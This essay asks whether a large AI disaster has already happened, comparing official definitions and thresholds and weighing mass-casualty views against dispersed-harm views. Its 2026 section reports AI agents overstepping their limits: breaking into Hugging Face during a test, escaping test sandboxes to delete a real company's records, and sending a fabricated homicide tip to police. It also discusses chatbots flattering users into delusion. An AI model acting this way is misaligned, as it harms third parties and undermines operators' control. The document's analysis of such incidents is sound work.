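# Has the first large AI disaster already happened? How to recognise AI harm inside institutional failures

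## What an AI disaster is and how large it must be

An AI disaster is a harm that an artificial intelligence system helped cause and that is large enough to disrupt a community or a society. People disagree on whether one has happened yet, and they tend to picture different kinds of disaster. Some picture an event like the fire that destroyed the airship *Hindenburg* as it landed at Lakehurst, New Jersey, in May 1937. Thirty-six people died, and cinema audiences soon saw the fire on newsreels. Others picture software at a benefits agency or an insurer making ten thousand wrong decisions. Each affected household receives a letter and doesn't know about the other cases, and there is nothing to film.

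People who expect something like the airship mostly think the first large AI disaster is still to come. Those who think of the letters tend to believe it has already happened as dispersed harm, which is spread over many people, places or years, so that no single event shows its size. A third group agrees that the letters did damage but blames the agency, which it thinks would have failed people with or without the software. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what counts as AI and what counts as a disaster, and studying cases will not settle that on its own.

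### The software in question

A benefits office that wants to catch overpayments could use rule-based automation or machine learning. Rule-based automation applies rules written by people, such as stopping a payment when declared income exceeds the limit, and learns nothing from data. Anyone who can read the program can explain why it stopped a given payment. With machine learning, developers fit the software's behaviour to data instead of writing it out. They would feed in several years of cases that investigators had marked as fraudulent or honest. The program would then give each new claim a risk score based on patterns that no official chose and that may be hard to put into words.

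A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a machine-learning system trained on text to produce and summarise text. In the benefits office, it might summarise a claimant's file in one page for the caseworker. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions in a loop, using tools, with little human approval of each step. It could open the file, check the tax record and send the letter itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that altered the system until the machine no longer worked.

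Many organisations keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a system's output before it takes effect. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a standard form for reporting AI harms, designed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). On the form, the reporter grades the system's autonomy on a scale that runs from software that only supports a person, through "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" (a person supervises), to "human-out-of-the-loop".

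A person who reviews a system's output can still miss its errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The same framework gives the example of a physician who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnosis tool. A caseworker who has two minutes for each file and a screen marked "high risk" is in much the same position, even though the decision is formally the caseworker's.

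### Official definitions and thresholds

The most widely used vocabulary also comes from the OECD. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health;
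- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss counted under property.

A serious AI incident is defined in the same way, except that the harm must be more severe: the death of a person or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda reserve the term "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts how a community or society functions and may strain or overwhelm its ability to cope without outside help. Its effects may be "immediate and localised, or widespread and lasting for a long period of time". Perset and Aranda based this definition on those the United Nations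 disaster office and the Red Cross federation use for disasters of any kind.

All three definitions are labelled "draft", and none contains a number. The OECD's later *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the guide to its public tracker of AI harms, keeps the same wording for incidents. The 2025 reporting form requires a severity rating, with "disaster" among the options, but the number of dead, injured or affected people is optional, so an official could tick "disaster" without giving a figure.

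Other bodies do use numerical thresholds. EM-DAT is an international disaster database designed in 1988. Its *Entry Criteria* requires an event to meet at least one of three conditions: at least ten people dead or missing, at least 100 people affected, or an emergency declaration or call for international assistance. The thresholds are low because the compilers want a broad inventory.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act sets a still lower threshold for a "serious incident". An incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a single death, serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights. Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a "serious AI incident" with the draft then under negotiation. The Act's reporting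 duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for recruitment and for decisions on public benefits, and to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) object that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

Two American states have written much higher thresholds into law, for a much smaller class of AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, which only a handful of companies build. Both laws set their thresholds in the definition of "catastrophic risk". An analysis for the California State Assembly and the bill text of the New York State Senate use the same wording to define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially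 contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of a short list of things, the first of which is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) abbreviates the human toll in the two laws to "50+", but the bill texts require more than fifty, so the smallest qualifying toll is 51. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

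| Definition | Deaths and injuries | Money | Single event? | Kind of AI covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, serious AI incident | One death, or serious harm to health | No figure | No, a series of events can count | Any AI system |
| OECD, AI disaster | No figure; disruption of a community or society | No figure | No, effects may be widespread and long-lasting | Any AI system |
| EM-DAT, disaster | 10 dead or missing, or 100 affected (an emergency declaration or call for international help also suffices) | No figure | Yes, recorded event by event | None in particular |
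| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | No figure | One incident or malfunction is enough | Reporting duties for high-risk systems and systemic-risk general-purpose models |
| California SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | Frontier models |
| New York RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | Frontier models with a link to New York; universities exempt |

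The 36 deaths in the *Hindenburg* disaster are more than three times EM-DAT's threshold, but they would not by themselves make it a catastrophe under the Californian or New York definitions, which also count serious injuries. Legislators wrote those two definitions to tell developers which risks to manage in advance, not to classify past events.

### Four choices

Whether an AI disaster has already happened depends on which software counts as AI, how much harm counts as large, whether many small harms can be added together, and what causal role the AI must play. If a disaster requires a frontier model, more than fifty victims, a single event and a direct causal link, the ten thousand letters cannot count as one, however much they harmed the people who opened them. With loose criteria on all four points, almost any large agency that runs error-prone software could nearly be said to have caused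 one.

Which software counts as AI matters most for older government systems. The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and the Californian and New York texts use the same verb. A machine-learned risk score clearly qualifies. A fixed income rule is harder to classify, because it produces a decision but a programmer did all the inferring beforehand. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. So an office that wrongly cuts off ten thousand households has caused an AI disaster if it used a learned model, but arguably not if it used a hand-written rule, even though the harm to the households is much the same.

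Limiting the question to the most advanced models excludes even more. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents that relies on journalism. She concluded that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", and many of her cases involve systems built for one narrow purpose. Her sample cannot show how common each kind of harm is, because press coverage favours striking stories, but it does show that a frontier-only definition leaves out many documented harms.

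The legal size thresholds are less well grounded than their precision suggests. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to another California State Assembly analysis, and the original RAISE bill set it at 100 or more, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. An event with 70 victims would have fallen short under both drafts but qualifies under both laws. The $1 billion threshold did not change, and most administrative errors fall far short of it. If ten thousand households each lost $2,000, the total would be $20 million. Reaching $1 billion would take a loss of $100,000 for each of those households, or half a million households losing $2,000 each.

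The OECD avoids the arbitrary number by considering whether a community can still function, but this makes the result depend on where the affected people live. Ten thousand wrongly stopped payments in one town could empty its shops and overwhelm its charities. Spread across a country of 25 million households, they would affect one household in 2,500, and the country would cope. The suffering is equal, but only the town's case would clearly count as a disaster. The clause about "widespread" and lasting effects suggests that Perset and Aranda wanted to allow for the national case too, but the definition does not specify how a thinly spread harm would test a society's capacity to cope.

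They are clearer about whether smaller incidents can be added together. They write that the accumulation of smaller incidents could lead to a serious one, and they chose the words "series of events" to allow for this. Since disasters are a subset of serious incidents, a series can in principle be a disaster too. Under the American laws it can't, because the threshold applies to each incident separately. If one AI system contributed to a death in each of 500 hospitals, that would count as 500 incidents with one victim each, all far below the threshold of 51. Because the deaths are never added together, harm dispersed in this way would fall outside the definition even if it killed 50,000 people.

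Such a rule still has a decent argument behind it, because any widely used product will pass any fixed total of harm given enough users and years. A system that makes 100 million decisions a year, with one fatal error per million, contributes to 100 deaths a year and may still be safer than the clerks it replaced. Anyone who adds up small harms therefore needs to know the exposure, which is the number of people, decisions or uses that could have involved harm. Mengesha and colleagues likewise point out that a rising incident count can reflect more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use.

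The unit of counting can change the total by several orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among users in the United States. They found twelve entries for 2025. Those entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, because three of them were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The range is rough because a language model did the counting and three other entries described safety tests rather than people in distress. Some harms have no unit to count. Hoffmann mentions the effect of overreliance on AI in education, which rarely shows up as separate incidents.

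The definitions differ on causation. The OECD accepts indirect causes, the American laws require a material contribution, and Hoffmann requires "a direct link" between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann is closer to the OECD than this suggests, since she counts failures of human oversight among the ways in which AI does harm. The reporting form of Perset and colleagues gives examples of indirect roles. Besides direct causes, contributing factors and failures to act, it lists overreliance and intentional misuse, human error by developers, operators or users, and systems that work as intended but break the law. The caseworker who approves every "high risk" flag falls under overreliance, so the software still has a role even though a person signed off. Finding out whether it made any difference in a particular case requires a counterfactual test of whether the harm would have happened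 without the AI system, and how large it would have been.

The definitions also differ on whether intentional harm counts. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* defines technological disasters as unintentional accidents and excludes conflict, violence and terrorism. The OECD includes deliberate misuse, and Hoffmann has a category of "harm by design" for systems such as military targeting software, which can do harm while working as their makers intended. An air strike on a target that software helped to select can therefore be a serious AI incident and still be excluded from EM-DAT, the standard database of the world's disasters.

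## The view that no large AI disaster has happened yet

People who think the first large AI disaster has not happened yet tend to define it narrowly and often argue from the history of older technologies. In June 2025 the Australian software engineer Sean Goedecke compared language models with trains and aeroplanes in *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*.

### Railways, airliners and language models

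No language model had caused a mass-casualty accident when Goedecke was writing, two and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He counts ChatGPT as the first publicly available language model. Railways and aeroplanes had both taken longer than that to have their first such accident. Locomotion No. 1, the first public passenger locomotive, entered service in September 1825, and the first mass-casualty railway accident came in May 1842, when a train to Paris derailed and at least fifty passengers died in the fire. The first passenger flight was in May 1908, and eleven years later a flight to Milan broke up in mid-air, killing all twelve passengers.

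Goedecke does not turn these gaps into a forecast, but a gap as long as the railways' would last until 2039, and one as long as the airlines' until about the start of 2034. If AI followed either pattern, four years without a mass-casualty accident would be unremarkable. But two cases are a weak basis for a rule, and calendar years are a poor measure because they don't account for how many people use a technology. In 1830, few people had ever ridden a train. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) quotes Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, as saying that AI is about five years past its "first aeroplane", except that this time every adult and child already has one.

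Measured by exposure, language models have had far more chances to go wrong than the early railways did. That they had not killed fifty people at once is some evidence that they rarely fail in that way, but it is not evidence about harms that reach people one at a time. The railways caused such harms too. William Huskisson, a British member of parliament, was killed by a locomotive in 1830, twelve years before the accident that Goedecke uses as the endpoint.

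Goedecke's claim is also narrower than his title, because it covers only language models. He grants in a footnote that other kinds of AI have been involved in many more deaths, through self-driving cars, industrial accidents, military targeting and autonomous drones. A reader who counts such systems as AI could accept his argument and still believe the disaster has already happened.

Within those limits, he considered how language models might already have contributed to deaths. Some users of the chatbot sites Character.AI and Chai AI had killed themselves, and he thought a mass shooter encouraged by a chatbot could become the first disaster. He also thought bad AI advice might influence public policy, where poor automation had already led to deaths in Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme. But he was unsure how much to blame the model for either disaster. He judged that language models were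 not persuasive enough to turn a person into a mass shooter, and if a government makes bad policy with AI, he asked, "isn't that ultimately the government's fault?"

Agents were the remaining candidate for the first large disaster, because with any other use of a language model, a person has to act on its output and can refuse. Goedecke's best guess was that a government or company would connect an agent to a debt-recovery, healthcare or landlord system, and that the agent would then harass people, deny them coverage or evict them.

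This guess fits poorly with his question about fault. A ministry that gives an agent control of its debt system is at least as much to blame as one that copies a policy from a chatbot. The difference is who takes the last step, and Goedecke seems to use that, rather than blame, to decide whether a disaster counts as an AI disaster. His example is also very unlike a derailed train, because wrong debt notices and refused treatments reach one household at a time, like the ten thousand letters from the benefits agency. He expected something like this to become the first "widely-recognized" disaster, but he did not explain who would connect the separate cases.

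### A disaster that everybody sees

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, has something closer to the train in mind. He told the *Guardian* that the *Hindenburg* fire had made the airship "a dead technology" and that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI", as quoted in Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*. He attributes this risk to "unbearable" commercial pressure to release a technology that is very promising but that nobody has tested as rigorously as he would like. His examples include a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI-driven decision that brings down a major company. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) adds an AI-driven breach of airline systems, and reports that he predicts one such failure will happen.

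The warning accompanied a lecture on 18 February 2026 but was not its main subject. The abstract in the Royal Society's *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026) describes systems that can't tell what is true and have no sense of the limits of their own knowledge. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that Wooldridge stressed he was not criticising AI, and that he contrasted language models with older software that computes precise, reliable answers to well-defined problems. The unreliability of language models is the technical half of his argument, because if a system is usually right but fails in ways nobody can predict, a company can test it for months and still miss a serious failure.

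Wooldridge and Goedecke mean different things by AI. A lethal update to a fleet of self-driving cars would count as a disaster for Wooldridge, while Goedecke puts self-driving cars in a footnote. Both assume that a disaster is a public event, and Wooldridge also requires that it change how people behave.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* fits that premise well. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, while millions of schoolchildren watched. A presidential commission traced the accident to a failed O-ring seal in a booster rocket and to managers who had ignored their engineers' warnings. NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two years and overhauled its approach to safety. AI has had no accident with effects on that scale. In a 2021 blog post that Cuthbertson quotes, the technology researcher Mario Herger predicted that people would take AI safety seriously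 only after an "AI Pearl Harbor", an attack in which an AI kills thousands of people or steals hundreds of billions of euros.

Anyone who wants to predict when companies and governments will change their habits has good reason to look for the kind of event that has changed them before. But this makes "no disaster yet" a claim about political response as well as harm, and serious harm doesn't always bring a political response. The US Navy's airship *Akron* crashed at sea in 1933 and killed 73 people, twice as many as the *Hindenburg*. It went down at night with no camera near it, whereas the *Hindenburg* burned in front of reporters. For this reason, flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* argues in reply to Wooldridge that the *Hindenburg* fire stood out because of its visibility, not its death toll.

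Change does not always require a single event. McGregor hopes his database will do for AI what acid rain, river pollution and oil spills did for environmental policy. Governments acted on acid rain even though, unlike an oil spill, it had no specific date or place.

Wooldridge himself worries about a harm of this second kind. Landymore describes Wooldridge's main concern as chatbots that flatter their users and can draw them into delusions, and cites an OpenAI estimate that more than half a million people a week have conversations with signs of psychosis. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused those signs, since people who are already ill also use chatbots. If even a small part of the harm is real, though, it will not take the form of a single visible disaster like an airship fire.

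### What agents did in 2026

An early test of Goedecke's forecast about agents came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In its August technical report, OpenAI called the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, and they estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports this figure and OpenAI's description of the episode as a "warning shot".

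Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that in June an OpenAI research agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July an Anthropic model made up a homicide and sent an anonymous tip about it to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its models had reached the internet by mistake during security tests. In one of these, a model that was supposed to attack a fictional business found a real one with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

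Totals of AI incidents are large and hard to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported cases of AI systems escaping their operators' control, counted 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites a much higher figure from the news site Axios for incidents at OpenAI and other companies. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus rightly asks about the others, because even one per cent of tens of thousands would be hundreds of cases. Neither figure comes with the number of agent runs behind it, so neither can show whether agents are becoming less reliable.

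Goedecke correctly predicted that agents would cause trouble because nobody has to approve each step. He also thought "misguided" agents were more likely to do damage in important systems than "misaligned" (actively malicious) ones. The Hugging Face agents fit his description of misguided agents, since according to OpenAI they were trying to pass a test. He was less accurate about the setting. He pictured a government or large company connecting a proven, safe model to an important system, but many of the 2026 incidents began in developers' tests of their own models. The Medicare case superficially resembles his healthcare example, but it involved a statistics portal, which does not decide whether anyone gets treatment.

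None of this was the disaster he forecast. Nobody has reported a death from these incidents. The Hugging Face break-in would be an AI incident under the OECD's definition if damage to a company's systems counts as harm to property, but it did not stop a community or a society from functioning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell regards the break-in as a serious loss of control. He told a conference in November that such events were so far "occurring in cyberspace", though he thought they could easily spread to financial markets.

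In the Hugging Face incident, which involved AI agents, the developer itself agrees that its AI was the cause, but the known harm is modest. In the disputed cases in war, medicine and welfare, people have died or lost their income, but there is no agreement on whether the software made any difference. A single case with both a clear AI cause and a large toll would end much of the disagreement, but agents had not produced one by late November 2026.

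One event that month briefly looked like a candidate for the first large AI disaster. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped flights from taking off across the country. Three days earlier it had extended SMART, an $875 million AI system for predicting congestion, to all 22 of its control centres. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) reports that officials and the company that designed SMART denied any link. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA blamed ageing equipment. Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and then a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

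The network update is a specific explanation that doesn't involve AI, and SMART only sends recommendations for people to consider. The only evidence for blaming SMART is the timing, although the FAA and the designer both had an interest in clearing it, and Democratic senators demanded answers about the root cause. Microsoft had to deny that AI agents caused an email outage at about the same time. Sudden public failures are easy to notice, but people may blame AI for them before anyone has checked, so widespread belief that AI caused a failure doesn't prove that it did.

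Deliberate misuse has done more measurable damage. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had used AI agents in attacks on South Korean financial institutions and stolen the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). The OECD's definition would cover this, but Goedecke was thinking of agents that go wrong by themselves, not agents that follow a criminal's instructions.

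Governments and AI companies began to change their behaviour in the autumn, even though AI agents had caused no deaths. Інше ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), a Ukrainian article on new AI laws, attributes a rush of legislation and lawsuits in September and October to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic test model that filed 20 visa applications with the US State Department. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the US president on independent checks of their most powerful models. Anthropic later proposed a law that would let a court halt a model if it posed a threat of killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

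The article probably gives the agents too much credit. Its list includes New York's rules on chatbots that talk to children and Danish protection for people's faces and voices, which address different problems. But the agreement and Anthropic's proposal at least begin the response that, going by the *Hindenburg* comparison, should come only after a catastrophe. If a disaster is whatever shocks people into acting, the Hugging Face break-in came closer to being one than many accidents that killed people. Few would call it a disaster for that reason, which suggests that the amount of harm matters too.

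### How much the definition decides

Goedecke concludes "not yet" partly because of what he chooses to count. He leaves out military systems and self-driving cars. Because he is waiting for a mass-casualty event, he does not count separate suicides linked to chatbots, however many there are. He leans towards blaming governments for the policies they make with AI. His forecast also requires the disaster to be widely recognised, which depends on journalists, courts and officials noticing it. Each choice is reasonable enough by itself, but together they exclude nearly every case in which people say AI has already done great harm, before anyone has examined the evidence.

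Wooldridge's version has a different problem. If a disaster has to end public interest in a technology, as the *Hindenburg* did with airships, then no accident counts as long as customers and investors carry on. The 1842 train fire near Paris was plainly a disaster, but it wouldn't count because people went on building railways. The AI industry's growth would also count as proof that no AI disaster has happened.

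A defender of the narrow view can answer that a claim is only worth making if it could turn out to be false. If a language-model agent killed a dozen people in one accident, that would refute "not yet", and people on every side could agree on it. Twelve deaths were enough in Goedecke's airline example, which is just above EM-DAT's minimum of ten and far below the American laws' "more than 50", so he has not set an impossibly high threshold. He also named the kind of system and the likely settings in advance, so anyone can now compare his forecast with events in 2026. The opposite claim, that AI's small harms already add up to a disaster, is much harder to refute if its supporters never specify which systems, what period and how many victims they mean.

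This is a good defence of some of his restrictions. Anyone can check whether a system was a language model, and usually how many people died. But the defence does not work for the question of fault, because after almost any accident investigators can find an organisation that installed the software carelessly or ignored a warning. NASA's managers ignored warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, but the O-ring failure was still a cause. If an institution's fault meant that the technology didn't count as a cause, almost no accident could ever count as an AI disaster.

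Requiring wide recognition also makes the claim harder to test. Suppose an agency lets an AI agent stop payments to ten thousand households by mistake, and twelve people die the following winter as a result. The death toll would equal that of the flight to Milan, and the deaths would have occurred in one of the settings Goedecke thought most likely. But there would be no wreckage, and he would have no reason to change his mind until somebody compared the death records with the list of stopped payments.

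## The view that AI disasters have happened but are spread over many small cases

Some people think AI has already caused large disasters that the public has missed because no one has added up the cases.

The blog flyingpenguin argued that AI disasters have already happened, spread over many small cases. It was replying to Wooldridge, who had called a *Hindenburg* moment "very plausible" in The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026). The blog alleges that UnitedHealth's algorithm denies insurance claims while patients die at home, that Tesla's software kills drivers and pedestrians, that AI-written police reports contain invented evidence, and that chatbots drive people towards suicide. The victims in such cases don't know one another. They or their families sue separately, if at all, and the company settles quietly, so each case is easier to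 ignore than the *Hindenburg* fire.

### The argument in steps

The post is a polemic and does not set out its reasoning in order, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The size of a disaster depends on how much harm people suffer, whether or not anyone films it.
2. AI systems have contributed to serious harm in many separate cases.
3. Taken together, the harm in those cases is as large as in events that everybody calls disasters.
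4. Companies and courts deal with the cases one at a time, so the public never sees the total.

Therefore at least one large AI disaster has already happened, and the absence of a famous one is no evidence to the contrary.

The crash of the *Akron* killed more people than the *Hindenburg* fire but is far less famous, which is good reason to think that a disaster's fame doesn't depend on its size. There is also good evidence that AI has contributed to many harms, including the more than 200 cases in Hoffmann's study. But flyingpenguin gives no figures or sources for these allegations, and without a total it doesn't follow that the harms add up to a disaster. The quiet settlements would explain how the public could overlook a large total, but the public would overlook a small one just as easily, so they aren't evidence that the total is large.

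flyingpenguin also claims that AI failures are "designed" to escape notice and that powerful institutions work to keep them apart. The argument doesn't need this. An agency sends ten thousand separate letters because it has ten thousand separate claimants, and the letters attract as little attention as they would if somebody had planned it that way.

The post's comparison with climate change denial is harder to defend. According to the post, people who wait for one dramatic event are ignoring data they already have. Climate scientists have temperature records that go back more than a century, but nobody has an equivalent record of AI harm. If companies hide the harm as well as flyingpenguin believes, it is hard to see how anyone could compile one.

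### Slow violence and accumulative risk

The idea that a catastrophe can be too gradual to notice is older than the dispute about AI. Nixon (2013), in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, uses the term "slow violence" for destruction that happens gradually and out of sight and has delayed, scattered effects. One of his examples is the Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958. Women there were giving birth to babies with fatal deformities well into the 1980s. He writes that such casualties usually pass "untallied and unremembered", and that politicians put off dealing with slow violence because the benefits would arrive after the next election.

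Other writers have since applied the term to AI. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, argues that AI's gradual effects could weaken both particular rights, such as privacy, and the assumptions on which human rights rest. *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) is about how the resources generative AI uses and the waste it produces affect places and generations far from the user.

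The term fits AI's environmental damage better than it fits the ten thousand letters. A household that loses its benefit may miss the rent within a month, so the harm to each household is quick and only the total is hard to see. The source of harm in the Marshall Islands was also known, with a date for every explosion, while a claimant may never learn that software was involved.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applies a related idea to the end of humanity or the permanent collapse of civilisation. A decisive risk is that one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources, would cause either outcome. An accumulative risk is that many smaller disruptions would weaken society until some trigger caused an irreversible collapse. She compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which looks minor.

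In her main scenario, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and unemployment have weakened governments and markets. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents, and the blackouts lead to a financial crash, riots and wider wars. Each of the earlier harms makes the next one worse and leaves governments less able to respond.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis gives flyingpenguin less support than it may seem to, because she is describing a future catastrophe that everyone would notice when the power failed. Someone could accept her whole hypothesis and still say that the first large AI disaster has yet to happen. The dispersed-harm argument concerns past harms and only requires adding them up. Her point that small harms may do more damage together than their sum suggests could still support it.

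Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, stay closer to everyday use. They imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the chatbot learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them. A reviewer who checked the replies one by one would approve them all. Li and colleagues call the tendency to underestimate such harms "trajectory neglect", and they give three reasons why the harms are hard to see:

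- Salience: a dangerous answer leaves a text that anyone can copy and inspect, while a slow loss of judgement leaves nothing so clear.
- Attribution: a lonely person may use a chatbot because of the loneliness, so the chatbot could be a cause, a response or both.
- Measurement: a researcher has to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline, and an average over all users can conceal a group that is doing badly.

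### How the harm gets hidden

Those reasons would apply even if every company published everything it knew. Companies, officials and courts add further obstacles.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. Journalists had already covered several suicides of chatbot users, so settling such cases does not hide the deaths, but it ends the lawsuits before a court decides whether the chatbot contributed.

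Secrecy makes the total harder to estimate. By May 2026 Google had not released the proportion of Gemini users who talk to it about suicide, so Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT held for every chatbot. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a more general problem, in which the developer usually sees the first signs of danger but has the least reason to report them, while the people who could assess the damage can't see what happened inside the system.

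People can also blame the human operator nearest to the machine for a failure the operator had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who faced possible manslaughter charges. Federal investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

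The caseworker who has two minutes to approve each "high risk" flag is in a similar position. If claimants complain, the caseworker's signature is on the file. But this extends Elish's idea beyond her evidence. Her cases are famous accidents, and she expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised event. It is a reasonable guess that they also form around thousands of unreported decisions. People in moral crumple zones are not always blameless, either. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shut off the pumps that were cooling the reactor, although the information they had in the control room about the water level was misleading.

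Ordinary labels can also hide AI failures. Elish notes that "pilot error" has long been a catch-all explanation for air crashes, and that "human error" usually means the operator's mistake and seldom the designer's. Offices use similar labels, such as "clerical error" and "stale data". Suppose a risk model uses last year's income and stops a payment to someone who has since lost her job. The agency can truthfully record the cause as stale data, even though a clerk might have phoned her and learned that she had lost her job. Anyone who later searches the files for AI failures will miss the case.

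Institutions often have no baseline from before they adopted the system. A benefits office that never counted its clerks' mistakes cannot tell whether its software makes more of them. AI companies have published some figures on distressed or dependent users, but Gomez and colleagues point out that these are single snapshots and that OpenAI and Anthropic define the problem differently. Until the companies agree on definitions and measure continuously, each in effect chooses its own baseline.

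Long delays can make it hard to connect a harm to its cause. In the Social Text interview *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon says that people who dump toxic electronic waste can avoid responsibility for the deaths because by then everyone has forgotten the dumping. Delays can also hide harm from software, though for less time. The public learned of the massive overdoses from the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, nearly two years after the first one. Incident databases can miss slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely produce an event to report, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes in a study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

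However, delay did not keep the technology from being blamed in the Therac-25 case, which Elish uses as her counterexample. By the time newspapers covered the overdoses, months of inquiries had traced them to a software error, and the manufacturer got the blame instead of the technicians. If somebody is investigating, a harm that comes to light slowly may be easier to explain than one that has to be explained the same day.

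### Adding unlike harms

All of this explains how a large total could stay hidden, but critics can object that no meaningful total exists. A suicide, a refused insurance claim and an invented line in a police report have no common unit, so counts of each can't be added into a single measure of harm.

Gomez and colleagues tested a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response by applying them to ten incidents. These included psychological harm from chatbots and the flood of sexualised images of real people that users made with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 an hour at its peak. Both cases scored 3 on a five-point severity scale in several categories, but the rules had no way of combining those scores into the 4 that counts as severe. The paper still rates the images 4 or 5 in aggregate and marks both cases for escalation, so the result seems to depend on how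 the assessor combines the scores. Gomez and colleagues accept that ranking deaths, distress and lost dignity on one scale involves value judgements.

A defender of the dispersed-harm view can reply by counting one kind of harm at a time. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a standard form of question: among these people who were exposed in this way, how many suffered this harm in this period? For the benefits agency, one could ask how many households lost their homes within a year of the software stopping their payments. The answer would be a meaningful number that can be compared with the toll of a flood.

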